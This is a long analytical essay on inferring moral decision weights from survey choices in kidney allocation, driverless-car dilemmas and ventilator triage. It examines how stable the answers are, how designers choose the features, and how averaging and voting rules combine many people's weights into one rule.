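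Yet a weighted sum can reproduce every choice this participant makes. Each feature has three levels, so patients differ by at most two steps on each. If the four features have weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 per step, one extra dependent adds 27 points, while the largest advantage on the other three features is 2 × (9 + 3 + 1) = 26. The sum therefore favors the same patient as the strict rule in all 6,561 possible comparisons. An analyst could divide the first weight by the last and report that one dependent is worth 27 extra decades of life, but the participant has no such rate, and any higher weight on dependents would fit equally well. When someone never trades an advantage on one feature for gains on the others in the cases shown, an analyst can infer a minimum trade-off rate from their choices but can't tell whether the rate is finite.

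Forced choices also hide refusals. Someone who thinks a comparison is improper can say so in an interview but has to pick a side in a two-button survey. Bigman and Gray found that many people choose equal treatment in dilemmas about driverless cars when a survey allows it.

### The same cases on different days

The second assumption is stability. Boerstler and colleagues tested it by repeating questions to the same people over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to up to ten sessions of 60 kidney cases each. Six cases appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers changed the order of the features and swapped the patients from left to right to make the repeated cases harder to recognize. They analysed only the participants who had answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first study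 and 52 in the second.

Almost everyone agreed about three of the six repeated cases in each study, and participants gave their usual answer in these cases at least 99 per cent of the time. They were less consistent in the controversial cases, which the researchers defined as those where less than 75 per cent of answers favoured the same patient. Boerstler and colleagues say that participants changed their answers in such cases around 10 to 18 per cent of the time, although the averages they report for individual cases range from 10 to 14 per cent. Only five of the 52 participants in the second study gave the same answer every time in all six cases.

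These figures count how often people depart from their own more common answer, so they can't exceed 50 per cent. They understate how often a retest would produce a different answer. Someone who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time will contradict themselves in about 24 per cent of pairs of answers (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Two other studies found similar rates. *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023) studied sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8 to 20 per cent of its participants changed their answer about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger kidney study, recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. On average, these participants departed from their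 usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when more features conflicted.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted separate models to each session and checked how often two models chose the same patient across all possible comparisons. The table gives the average agreement between logistic regression models. The last row comes from artificial participants who faced the same cases and always followed a strict order of priorities, like the one described above.

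| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| Artificial participant, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |

The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about five percentage points more than with others. But they compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions (several hundred answers), and compared each person with themselves using models fitted to single sessions (60 answers). Fewer answers mean more estimation error, which lowers agreement. Even the artificial participants, who never changed their rule, produced models that disagreed in about a tenth of comparisons. People probably resemble their earlier selves more than the table suggests.

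The last row is the researchers' main evidence that people change how they decide between sessions, since real participants' models agreed less than the artificial participants' models did. However, the artificial participants also answered without noise. A real person with stable weights who wavers in close calls would answer slightly differently in each session, so the models fitted to those sessions would agree less. A fairer benchmark would simulate each person's answers from their own fitted weights, with noise from the choice rule, and fit a model to each simulated session. If the real sessions' models agreed much less than the simulated sessions' models, that would be evidence of changing weights.

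### How much of the instability is noise

The logistic choice rule predicts near-perfect stability in easy cases and frequent changes in hard ones. Under this rule, a person gives their usual answer 99 per cent of the time when the utilities of the two options differ by 4.6, and 86 per cent when they differ by 1.8.

The data fit this prediction fairly well. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and calculated how far apart the two patients' scores were. In the controversial cases, people with a larger gap gave more consistent answers (a correlation of 0.43). Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers, because in all three controversial cases of the second study, people took longer when they went against their usual choice. In the case with patients A and B, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. Kim and colleagues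 also found, in the Moral Machine data, that people answered more slowly when the decision was close.

Keswani and colleagues conclude from similar correlations that instability is more than random noise, since it depends on how difficult people find a case and how many features they use. But a choice rule with purely random noise would also produce more changed answers in difficult cases, because noise has the most influence there. The correlation with difficulty is therefore compatible with constant weights.

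Repeated questions can also show whether a choice probability reflects each person wavering, as Thurstone interpreted it, or people differing in ways that the features leave out, as McFadden did. Single answers can't show this. In the case with patients A and B, 53 per cent of all answers in the second study favoured A. If every participant had had a 53 per cent chance of choosing A each time, their more common answer would have made up about 59 per cent of 20 answers on average, but it made up 86 per cent. Most of the split therefore came from people who reliably disagreed with each other, and a smaller part from people who contradicted themselves.

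Some changes are harder to explain with a fixed amount of noise. In the larger study, models from two sessions agreed slightly less when more time had passed between the sessions (a correlation of −0.12). Keswani and colleagues also trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. If weights and noise were constant, the error rate would stay flat. For the 153 least stable participants, it rose as the test questions got further from the training session, and this trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

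Either the weights or the noise must have changed. If people's weights changed, a model trained on their later answers would predict those answers as well as the original model predicted the early ones, whereas if people became more careless, no model would predict the later answers well. The researchers do report that the least stable participants' feature importances moved further and further over the sessions. But their measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only increase, even if every change is an estimation error.

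Participants whose answers to repeated cases were more stable showed a clearer pattern, relying more over time on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case their early answers are the better guide to their values. Or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case their later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't settle this, because choices don't show why someone changed. They recommend also asking people for their reasons, although the interviews showed that this can prompt further changes.

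Some answers may not express a preference at all. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse asked people the same survey questions at different times and found that many answered almost at random. Answers from people without a real opinion became known as non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the human ratings used to train language models contain many non-attitudes. They count an answer as a genuine preference only if it isn't a non-attitude, a constructed preference (one put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind) or a measurement artifact (such as the result of misreading the task).

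Their data are ratings of chatbot conversations, not responses to moral dilemmas. They looked at 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the non-attitude cases, someone rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. The classification also depends on their judgement of whether the exchange contained anything to have a preference about.

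Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better model of noise would not solve all of these problems, because the categories need different remedies. Researchers should, they say, discard or downweight non-attitudes, but respond to constructed preferences by improving the questions. They also found that less consistent raters judged prompts to be about 13 points less harmful on average, a shift that noise symmetric around the true rating can't explain.

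In pairwise comparisons, non-attitudes instead weaken all the estimated preferences, because a person without an opinion chooses each patient half the time if the sides are randomized. Suppose 20 per cent of someone's answers are coin flips. A choice they would otherwise make 87 per cent of the time drops to 80 per cent, and one they would make 98 per cent of the time drops to 88 per cent. In log-odds, the first preference shrinks from 1.9 to 1.4 and the second from about 4 to 2. Because strong preferences shrink more than weak ones, a single noise scale can't correct for the coin flips, and the coin flips can distort trade-off rates as well as weights.

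The kidney data contain few random answers. If people departed from their usual answer in at most 1 per cent of easy cases, at most about 2 per cent of their answers to those cases can have been coin flips. These people passed attention checks and kept coming back for two weeks, so the share may be higher in a typical online survey.

In hard cases, however, the model predicts a 0.5 probability of choosing either patient, both for someone who sees strong reasons on each side and for someone who has no view about any of the features. Boerstler and colleagues point out that switching between two patients can be a consistent strategy for someone who is indifferent. Changing the case can distinguish the two kinds of people. If patient B would gain ten more years of life than before, someone with evenly balanced reasons should start to choose B reliably, while someone without an opinion will keep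 switching. Four of the 20 interviewees were instead uncertain because they wanted more information about the patients. If they make different assumptions each time, their answers will change even if their values don't.

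## Who chooses the features, and what that choice decides

Some of the people interviewed about kidney patients wanted more information than the researchers had given them. That information could not have a weight of its own. This simple fact is the first step in an argument about who really decides when an algorithm follows people's inferred weights:

1. A model can give weight only to the features in its feature set.
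2. The designers decide what a question shows, how the model codes it and which answers people can give.
3. Other reasonable decisions on these points would have produced different verdicts from the same people.
4. Therefore, the designers settle part of the verdict before anyone answers.

The first two premises are true of every study described so far. The third needs evidence, because the designers' decisions might make little difference in practice. Even if the conclusion is true, the respondents still determine the size and sign of each weight.

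### What the question shows

The Moral Machine has scenario templates for sex, fitness and social status, but none for race, religion or disability. A car that followed the inferred weights would therefore lean toward saving women, athletes and executives, and it would ignore race. Respondents did not choose this set of features, and they might have chosen a different one. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) asked 525 UK residents which features doctors should ignore when there are too few ventilators. The most common answers were race (56 per cent) and gender (45 per cent). These people were considering hospitals, not cars, but they put both features in the same category, whereas the Moral Machine includes only the second.

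This becomes a problem when someone turns the whole list of weights into a rule.

Leaving out a feature can matter just as much. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) estimated weights for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The researchers asked 100 people to name four attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Eighteen people said that having dependents ought to count, and five said it ought not to. But the researchers kept only the three most popular categories: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Their weights therefore give equal priority to two patients who differ only in whether they have dependents. Later kidney studies included dependents, and for some participants, such as P4, this was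 one of the most important features.

### How the model codes it

Designers also have to decide how to classify each thing on the screen. Kim and colleagues gave doctors their own feature and called a doctor "a rare and valuable member in society". Someone else could reasonably group doctors with executives as high-status people. The same choices would then look like a preference for status, a preference that visitors to the Moral Machine mostly rejected when they set the sliders.

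The difference seems to matter to people. In a second survey, Chan and colleagues asked 505 UK residents whether each of 30 features should count for or against a patient who needs a ventilator. About two-thirds wanted to favour health workers who had caught COVID-19 from patients, but more than three-quarters thought that being a politician or a celebrity should make no difference. A single feature for high status would combine these opinions.

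In the same survey, the researchers split criminal history into two features because they suspected that people had different crimes in mind. On a scale from −3 (strongly against the patient) to +3 (strongly in favour), a violent crime scored −0.65 on average and a serious but non-violent one scored −0.03. A model with one feature for criminal history would give both the same weight.

Freedman and colleagues had to turn each of their broad categories into two specific descriptions. Age became 30 or 70 years old, health-related behaviour became one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and general health became no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. Participants in the first survey had also mentioned diet and drug use, so the weight on drinking represents several habits that people may judge differently.

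Kim and colleagues suggest that future models could learn the coding from data. That would make it less arbitrary, though the designers would still decide which characters people judge.

### Which answers people can give

Bigman and Gray tested the effect of the answer format by randomly assigning 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to one of two surveys about how to program driverless cars. In one survey, people had to choose which of two groups a car should kill. The other added the option of treating the lives of both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent of people saved women, but 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment when it was available.

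The Moral Machine team responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), which also reported the slider data. They pointed out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not, which made equal treatment sound better. An equally accurate wording of the third option would have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

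Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 people, the third option was for cars to decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), although 53.1 per cent wanted them to spare people who obey the law over those who break it. Awad and colleagues compared the two studies and found that support for equal treatment had dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

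Both versions of the third option also fail to tell the car what to do. If a car must hit either a man or a woman, it still needs a way to decide between them when it ignores their sex. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore replaced the third option with three specific rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Each of their 102 participants judged all three rules in dilemmas about age, sex and status. People chose the impartial option 76 per cent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 per cent when it meant choosing at random and 61 per cent when it meant alternating.

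| Third option | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule | 89.5% | 41.2% |

A large majority wanted cars to ignore sex, whatever the wording. Most people also wanted cars to ignore age in the first two surveys, but in the third, 58.8 per cent of answers favoured saving the child. The samples differ, and the last one is small, so wording may not explain the whole change. The change is still good evidence for the third premise, because all three options are reasonable ways to ask whether a car should ignore age.

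### When one feature stands in for another

A feature that the designers leave out can still affect the weights, because people may infer it from something they can see. Suppose a respondent doesn't care about age at all and gives a weight of 0.1 to each year of life that a transplant would add. The survey mentions only the patients' ages, 30 and 70. The respondent assumes that the younger patient would gain 25 years and the older one 10, so the gap in utility is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, and the respondent chooses the younger patient 82 per cent of the time. A model whose only feature is "young" attributes all of this to age:

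fitted weight on youth = true weight on youth + weight per year × assumed difference in years = 0 + 0.1 × 15 = 1.5

This model predicts the respondent's answers well except in unusual cases. Suppose a 30-year-old with other illnesses would gain only 5 years of life and a healthy 70-year-old would gain 12. If the respondent knew this, they would choose the older patient 67 per cent of the time. The model still predicts an 82 per cent chance that they would choose the younger one.

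Randomizing the questions doesn't solve this, because people still bring their own assumptions about how age relates to things the question doesn't mention.

Something similar probably happens in real surveys. In Chan and colleagues' first survey, 81 per cent of participants named age as a feature doctors should consider. Of their explanations, 64 per cent were medical, such as life expectancy or the prospect of recovery, and only 7 per cent explicitly appealed to non-medical considerations. The second survey listed life expectancy and the chance of survival as separate features, and only 21 per cent of participants wanted being older to count against a patient. The surveys used different people and different questions, but we would expect this result if many people in the first survey used age as a proxy for medical features.

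Freedman and colleagues' patient descriptions gave age but not life expectancy. In their first survey, eight participants had suggested considering a patient's expected future, including life expectancy, and only one had objected, but this category didn't make the final list. The weight on age may therefore partly reflect the extra years that people expected a 30-year-old to gain.

### Would an irrelevant feature get a weight of zero?

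Awad and colleagues defend including features such as sex or age by arguing that someone who thinks cars should ignore age can ignore it when answering. Every Moral Machine scene involves at least two considerations, so this person can always decide based on another one, such as whether the car has to swerve. If millions of people had done this, the analysis would have found no preference about age. On this view, including an irrelevant feature is harmless because the data will show that it is irrelevant.

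This works for people who ignore the feature, but others may use it only because they have to choose somehow. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to the two surveys, so we can assume the two groups had similar views. If 87.7 per cent would save women when forced to choose and 97.9 per cent would choose equal treatment when allowed, then at least 87.7 + 97.9 − 100 = 85.6 per cent would do both. A logistic model fitted to the forced answers would give being a woman a weight of about 2, even though nearly everyone in that population thinks sex should make no difference.

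The forced survey is an extreme case, because its question about men and women gave people no other basis for choosing. The Moral Machine gave them other bases, and sex had a much smaller effect there. The effect was still not zero, even though people most often set the slider for sex to equal treatment.

Showing a feature may also suggest to people that it matters. A respondent who repeatedly sees patients described by their drinking habits could reasonably conclude that the researchers consider drinking relevant. Both surveys about patients used age as an example in their instructions, and participants in both named age most often. Freedman and colleagues say this probably biased their participants toward mentioning age. They chose the example partly because age had been a common answer in informal versions of the survey, so they hoped the effect would be small. Neither survey had a comparison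 group that saw no example, so we don't know how large the effect was.

Only 3 per cent of participants in Chan and colleagues' first survey named pregnancy as relevant, but 86 per cent in the second wanted it to count in a patient's favour. Seeing it on the list may have given participants the idea that it should count, or it may have reminded them of something they already cared about.

Showing people a feature doesn't by itself make them treat it as relevant, however. The same list included being female and belonging to a minority race, and more than 75 per cent of participants said that each should count neither for nor against a patient, an answer they could give because the scale had a zero. The reply that irrelevant features will get no weight is therefore much more convincing when people can answer that a feature is irrelevant than when they have to pick a side.

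### Asking the public which features should count

One remedy is to let the public choose the features. Bigman and Gray's third study came close to this by asking 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on structural features, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. Of the participants, 89.9 per cent chose the first car. But the researchers had chosen the two feature sets, so participants could not ask for a car that used age but not status.

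Open-ended questions give people more freedom, but the answers depend on what comes to mind. The table compares how many people named a feature in Chan and colleagues' first survey with how people judged it in the second.

| Feature | Named as relevant | Judgement when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 81% | 21% count being older against the patient |
| Having dependents | 36% | 57% in favour, 41% neutral |
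| Responsibility for catching COVID-19 | 6% | 39% against, 44% neutral |
| Pregnancy | 3% | 86% in favour |

An open question alone would have put age at the top of the list and missed pregnancy. Asking one group to suggest features and another to judge them reduces this problem. The second survey can still include only features that somebody suggested, but one person's suggestion is enough.

The researchers still have to decide how popular a feature must be to be included. All eight of the categories in Freedman and colleagues' results had more supporters than opponents, including criminal record (nine to four) and contribution to society (seven to three). The researchers kept only the top three because support fell from 44 people for the third category to 18 for the fourth. A short list also lets every participant judge every pair, since three features with two levels each make only eight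 patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. Adding dependents would have made 120 pairs, and including all eight categories would have made 32,640. With a longer list, designers have to show each person a sample of the pairs and rely more on the model's assumptions.

Even from a perfect survey, designers would learn only which features people want to use. Ten of the 525 participants in Chan and colleagues' first survey refused to name any, and five of those ten said that picking relevant features at all was unfair or discriminatory. A list of features based on majority support doesn't represent this view.

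### Screening by experts

Professional bodies, ethicists or legislators can instead remove features they consider unacceptable. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transportation researcher Noah Goodall complained that Moral Machine respondents suggested unethical actions, such as "prioritizing dogs over criminals". Some systems involve ethicists from the start. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* describes one, GenEth, which uses machine learning to find logical rules that fit a set of examples. The article reports that ethicists helped GenEth's creators codify the principles for each area of application.

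Screening can leave out a feature that most people want considered, as the British Medical Association's guidance on ventilators shows. Under the guidance, doctors were to aim for the greatest medical benefit and could not base decisions on age or disability as such. They could consider a patient's probability of survival and whether the patient was an essential worker. The public agreed with much of this, but a majority also wanted to favour patients with dependents, which the guidance did not include.

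Other experts drew up different lists. Chan and colleagues report that Australia's health department gave priority to vulnerable groups, people with dependents and frontline medical workers when patients would benefit equally, while an American expert panel suggested children or pregnant women. Screening features against such a list therefore lets the experts who write it determine part of the result. However, they usually have to publish and defend their list, whereas the features a researcher chooses may go unnoticed.

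Screening can also fail if designers delete a forbidden feature before they fit the model. Suppose a respondent gives a weight of 1.0 to youth and 0.1 to each year gained, and the younger patient in every question gains 15 more years than the older one. The younger patient's total advantage is 1.0 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.5. A model without age attributes all of this advantage to years gained, so it gives each year a weight of 2.5 / 15, or about 0.17. The preference for youth remains in the model as part of the larger weight on years gained.

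Designers can avoid this by varying age independently of years gained, fitting the model with both, and setting the weight on age to zero only when they use the model to make decisions. A feature that is unacceptable in the final rule may therefore still belong in the survey.

### Discovering features in people's choices

Designers can also use people's choices to look for features their model is missing. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) did this in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, using 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions about two groups of pedestrians. Their starting model had 22 weights: one for each of the twenty character types, one for whether the car must swerve to save a group, and one for whether the group is crossing illegally.

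The obvious way to improve such a model is to examine the scenes where its predictions are furthest from people's answers. But answers contain noise, and the average squared error includes it:

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

Here y is what people answered, g is the model's prediction, f is the true pattern behind the answers and σ² is the variance of the noise. The researchers want to reduce the first term on the right, but the largest errors in a huge dataset often come from the second. In the scene with the biggest error, 99.4 per cent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar scenes, 11 to 26 per cent chose to kill the humans, so the 99.4 per cent result was probably a fluke.

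Agrawal and colleagues therefore used a neural network as a stand-in for the true pattern. It had 42 inputs, which described both groups, the car's position and the signal, and more than 3,000 adjustable parameters. They then repeated four steps:

1. Train the network and the simple model on the same choices.
2. Find the scenes where their predictions differ most.
3. Look for what these scenes have in common, and describe it as a new feature.
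4. Add the feature to the simple model and fit it again.

This method is called scientific regret minimization because it counts against the simple model only the errors that a better model could have avoided. It works once there is enough data for the network's predictions to be closer to the true pattern than people's noisy answers are.

*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, a preliminary version of this research, describes a dilemma in which a car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally and can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. In that version, people saved the woman 78 per cent of the time. The network predicted 80 per cent, but the simple model predicted only 41 per cent, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value it assigned to a woman and a cat. The researchers concluded that people apply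 a separate principle when humans are set against animals. They found a similar problem in dilemmas between old and young people, and added features for both.

Later rounds added finer distinctions, such as doctors versus other humans, and combined features with the signal and the car's position. The table shows how well the models predicted choices in scenes not used to fit them.

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
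|---|---|
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Starting model, with swerving and the signal | 75.6% |
| After the first round of new features | 76.0% |
| After the fourth round | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The new features raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, but they changed what the weights mean. In the final model, a dog has a weight of 0.333 and a man 0.339. Most of the preference for humans is in the separate feature for humans against animals, which has a weight of 1.034. Anyone who read only the character weights would think people value dogs about as much as men.

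The researchers also tried an automatic search. It started with 1,562 features, including combinations of two or three of the original ones, and repeatedly removed those without a clear effect. The resulting model was only slightly more accurate than the starting model. Human judgement in the third step therefore contributed a lot, so designers were still choosing the features.

Patterns found by searching through data may be accidental, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in preregistered experiments with 2,086 participants. The first was that people favour humans over animals less strongly when the human is a criminal. Participants chose between saving a dog and saving one of four people. They saved a criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. This supports the feature.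 But a majority saved the criminal in every version of the experiment, compared with 37 to 56 per cent in the original Moral Machine data, and this qualifies Goodall's complaint.

The second pattern concerned children who cross illegally. In a model that adds up a weight for each character, adding the same adult to both sides of a choice between a girl and an old woman makes no difference. But in the Moral Machine data, people were less willing to save children who were crossing illegally if an adult was with them, perhaps because they held the adult responsible. Three of the four predicted differences were significant in the new experiment. However, the supplementary table shows that people saved the young side more often when an adult was present, which contradicts both the text and the original data. The column headings may be switched. If they aren't, the experiment found the opposite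 of the predicted effect.

The third pattern was that people give some pedestrians less benefit of the doubt. When there was no signal, they treated a man or a large person in the car's path almost like someone crossing illegally. Participants saved an adult man 14 per cent of the time without a signal, against an average of 25 per cent across legal and illegal crossings. For women and athletes, the rate without a signal was close to that average. All four predicted differences were significant.

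### What discovery cannot find

Every feature that Agrawal and colleagues added is a combination of the network's 42 inputs. The network could show that age matters more in some scenes than in others, but not that people care whether a pedestrian has children, because no scene contained that information. The six features added in the first round matched the six templates that the Moral Machine team had used to build most of the scenes. Finding features outside the data requires another source, such as open-ended surveys, interviews or suggestions from a language model.

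More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal a preference for equal treatment either, because respondents had no button for it.

The network also learned from everyone's choices together. Suppose 5 per cent of people consider a certain feature decisive and everyone else ignores it. Even if that feature reverses all of the minority's choices, it changes the overall percentages by at most five points. The method would probably miss this feature, because it concentrates on the largest disagreements between the two models, which were more than 40 points in the first round. Fitting a separate model to each person could reveal the feature, but this would need far more answers per person than a Moral Machine session provides.

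A feature that improves predictions may be one that a machine should not use. The weight for choices between criminals and animals made the model describe people more accurately, but a car that adopted it would be more willing to hit a criminal to spare a dog.

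## Combining many people's weights into one rule

People who agree on which features matter can still weigh them differently, but a driverless car can carry out only one decision. Someone therefore has to choose an aggregation method, which combines many people's weights or choices into one decision rule. The simplest method averages the weights. Another uses each person's fitted model to cast a vote in every new case. The two methods usually select the same option, but not always.

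### One model from 1.3 million

Noothigattu and colleagues started with 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors. To each visitor they fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model, which is a weighted sum of the features with Thurstone's normal curve as the choice rule. They then averaged the 1.3 million lists of weights:

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

A car in a dilemma would use these average weights to calculate each option's utility, then choose the option with the highest utility. The researchers merged the models in advance because a car has only a split second to decide, too little time to evaluate 1.3 million models. Averaging suits linear models because an option's utility under the average weights equals the average of its utilities for all the voters.

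But why choose by average utility instead of holding a vote? With three or more options, there are many ways to count votes. Plurality rule counts only first choices, while the Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the two can elect different winners from the same ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under one assumption, it makes no difference which rule we use. If the population's preferences follow a single Thurstone-Mosteller model, the option with the highest average utility wins, or at least ties for first place, under every voting rule with these properties:

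- **Anonymity.** It doesn't matter who cast which ballot.
- **Neutrality.** The rule treats all options alike, so if two options trade places on every ballot, they also trade results.
- **Monotonicity.** Moving a winning option up on some ballots can't make it lose or turn a losing option into a winner.

Most common rules, including plurality and Borda, qualify. The proof compares two options, a and b, where a has the higher average utility. Under the model, any ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. Suppose a rule elected b and rejected a. By only moving b up and a down, we could produce the original set of ballots with a and b exchanged. Monotonicity implies that b still wins and a still loses, but neutrality implies that a now wins, a contradiction.

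The assumption of a single model is strong because it requires all voters to share the same average weights and differ only by random noise. The summary model meets this requirement by construction, but the 1.3 million separate models don't, so the theorem can't show that real voters would elect the same option.

Noothigattu and colleagues checked this on 3,000 test cases. They drew voters at random, used each voter's fitted model to rank the options, and combined the rankings with the Borda count. The summary model gave the same winner in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure how much averaging loses, but they don't show how often people would agree with the car's choice, because both winners came from fitted models rather than real votes.

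### When the average and the majority disagree

Suppose 55 per cent of people give a feature a weight of +1 and 45 per cent give it −1. The average is 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.1. When the options differ only in this feature, the choice depends only on the sign of the average, so the averaged rule always gives the majority's answer.

If 80 per cent of people give the feature a weight of +0.5 and 20 per cent give it −3, the average is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The minority then wins every case that the feature decides, although four out of five people want the opposite.

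That might be a good result if the minority cared six times as much. But each person's weight is measured relative to the noise in their answers, so the minority may care no more than anyone else and just answer more consistently. If they had answered with six times as much noise, their weight would have been −0.5, the average would have been +0.3, and the majority would have won. The problem is worse with only 14 answers per person, because a consistent person can then get an enormous weight.

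A vote limits this effect, since even the most consistent person has only one ballot. In Noothigattu and colleagues' test, each vote is partly random, with probabilities set by the person's fitted model. In the second example, the 80 per cent would choose the option with the feature 69 per cent of the time and the others almost never would, so it would win with about 55 per cent of the vote, but it would lose under the average weights. The 98.2 per cent agreement therefore suggests that splits like this rarely decide cases in the Moral Machine data.

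*A knapsack for collective decision-making* (2024) found a similar advantage for the Borda count in simulations of groups choosing between projects. Large errors by one group could skew an arithmetic mean, but the Borda count's fixed range of points limited their effect. But when errors were smaller, the Borda count was the worst method in some settings.

*Balancing Democracy*, by Nitzan and Nitzan, describes a conflict between two principles, majority rule and recognition of how strongly people feel. It compares voting rules by how much each can be expected to erode the principle it violates, and by this measure majority rule does better than the Borda count. The two rules are identical when there are only two options, so the comparison matters only when there are three or more.

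### How often a minority gets its way

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined averaging when a population has a majority group and a minority group, and everyone within a group has the same weights. The squares of each person's weights add up to 1. This removes overall differences in noise and in how much people care, so a minority can't win by having larger weights.

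Each list of weights can be pictured as an arrow. Two groups with the same trade-off rates have arrows that point the same way, and groups that disagree about everything have arrows 180 degrees apart. If the options vary equally in every direction, the groups disagree about a share of comparisons equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180. The average lies somewhere between the two arrows, and the minority's share of the disputes is:

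share won by minority = angle(average, majority) / angle(minority, majority)

For a minority of 30 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between groups | Comparisons in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it loses most heavily when disagreement is greatest. The 55/45 example is the same as the last row, but with a larger minority. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that members of a real group differ from one another, but argue that the problem remains when they do. The exact percentages depend on options varying equally in every direction, and Moral Machine scenes don't vary that way because they are built from templates and head counts.

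### Strategic answers

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone answers honestly. Feffer and colleagues also let each group report false weights to pull the average toward its true ones. They looked for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of reports where neither group could gain by changing only its own.

They proved that in any such equilibrium the average equals the majority's true weights, so the majority wins every dispute. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exactly offset it with its own report. If the majority didn't get everything it wanted, it would change its report, so that outcome would be unstable.

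An equilibrium doesn't always exist. If α is the minority's share of the population, there is one only when the angle between the groups' true weights is less than:

180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

The limit is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30 per cent and about 125 degrees for one of 45 per cent. Above the limit, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the reports of groups that are nearly equal in size and strongly opposed never stabilise.

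Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group don't need to coordinate, as long as they know the direction of the average and the size of each group. Moral Machine visitors knew neither, and one person in 1.3 million has almost no influence. The result is more relevant to a small panel whose members know each other's views. But exaggerating takes less knowledge. A panel member who wants age to count slightly more can save the younger patient every time, which produces a very large weight on age unless the analyst limits the size of the weights.

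One remedy is to use the median weight on each feature instead of the mean. No individual can then gain by lying, although a group acting together still can. But in the two-group population the median is the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

Medians can also contradict each other when people judge connected questions. Suppose three people say how much one consideration is worth in terms of another:

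| | Life-decades per dependent | Waiting years per life-decade | Waiting years per dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Median** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

Each person's answers are consistent, because the first two numbers multiply to give the third. The medians are inconsistent, since 2 × 3 is 6, not 4. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves a general version of this problem. Except in simple cases, a rule that accepts any consistent answers and treats all people and all issues alike cannot both resist manipulation and always give consistent results.

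Choosing one person at random and using that person's weights removes the incentive to lie and gives a minority a chance of winning proportional to its size. Feffer and colleagues note the usual objections that this leaves too much to luck and ignores everyone who isn't chosen.

### Voting case by case

Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, studied a system that keeps the individual models and uses a voting rule to combine their predictions for each dilemma. Because the models make mistakes, the researchers looked for rules that are likely to pick the same winner from predicted preferences as from true ones. They proved that the Borda count is robust in this sense, and that rules that always follow the majority's preference between each pair of options are not.

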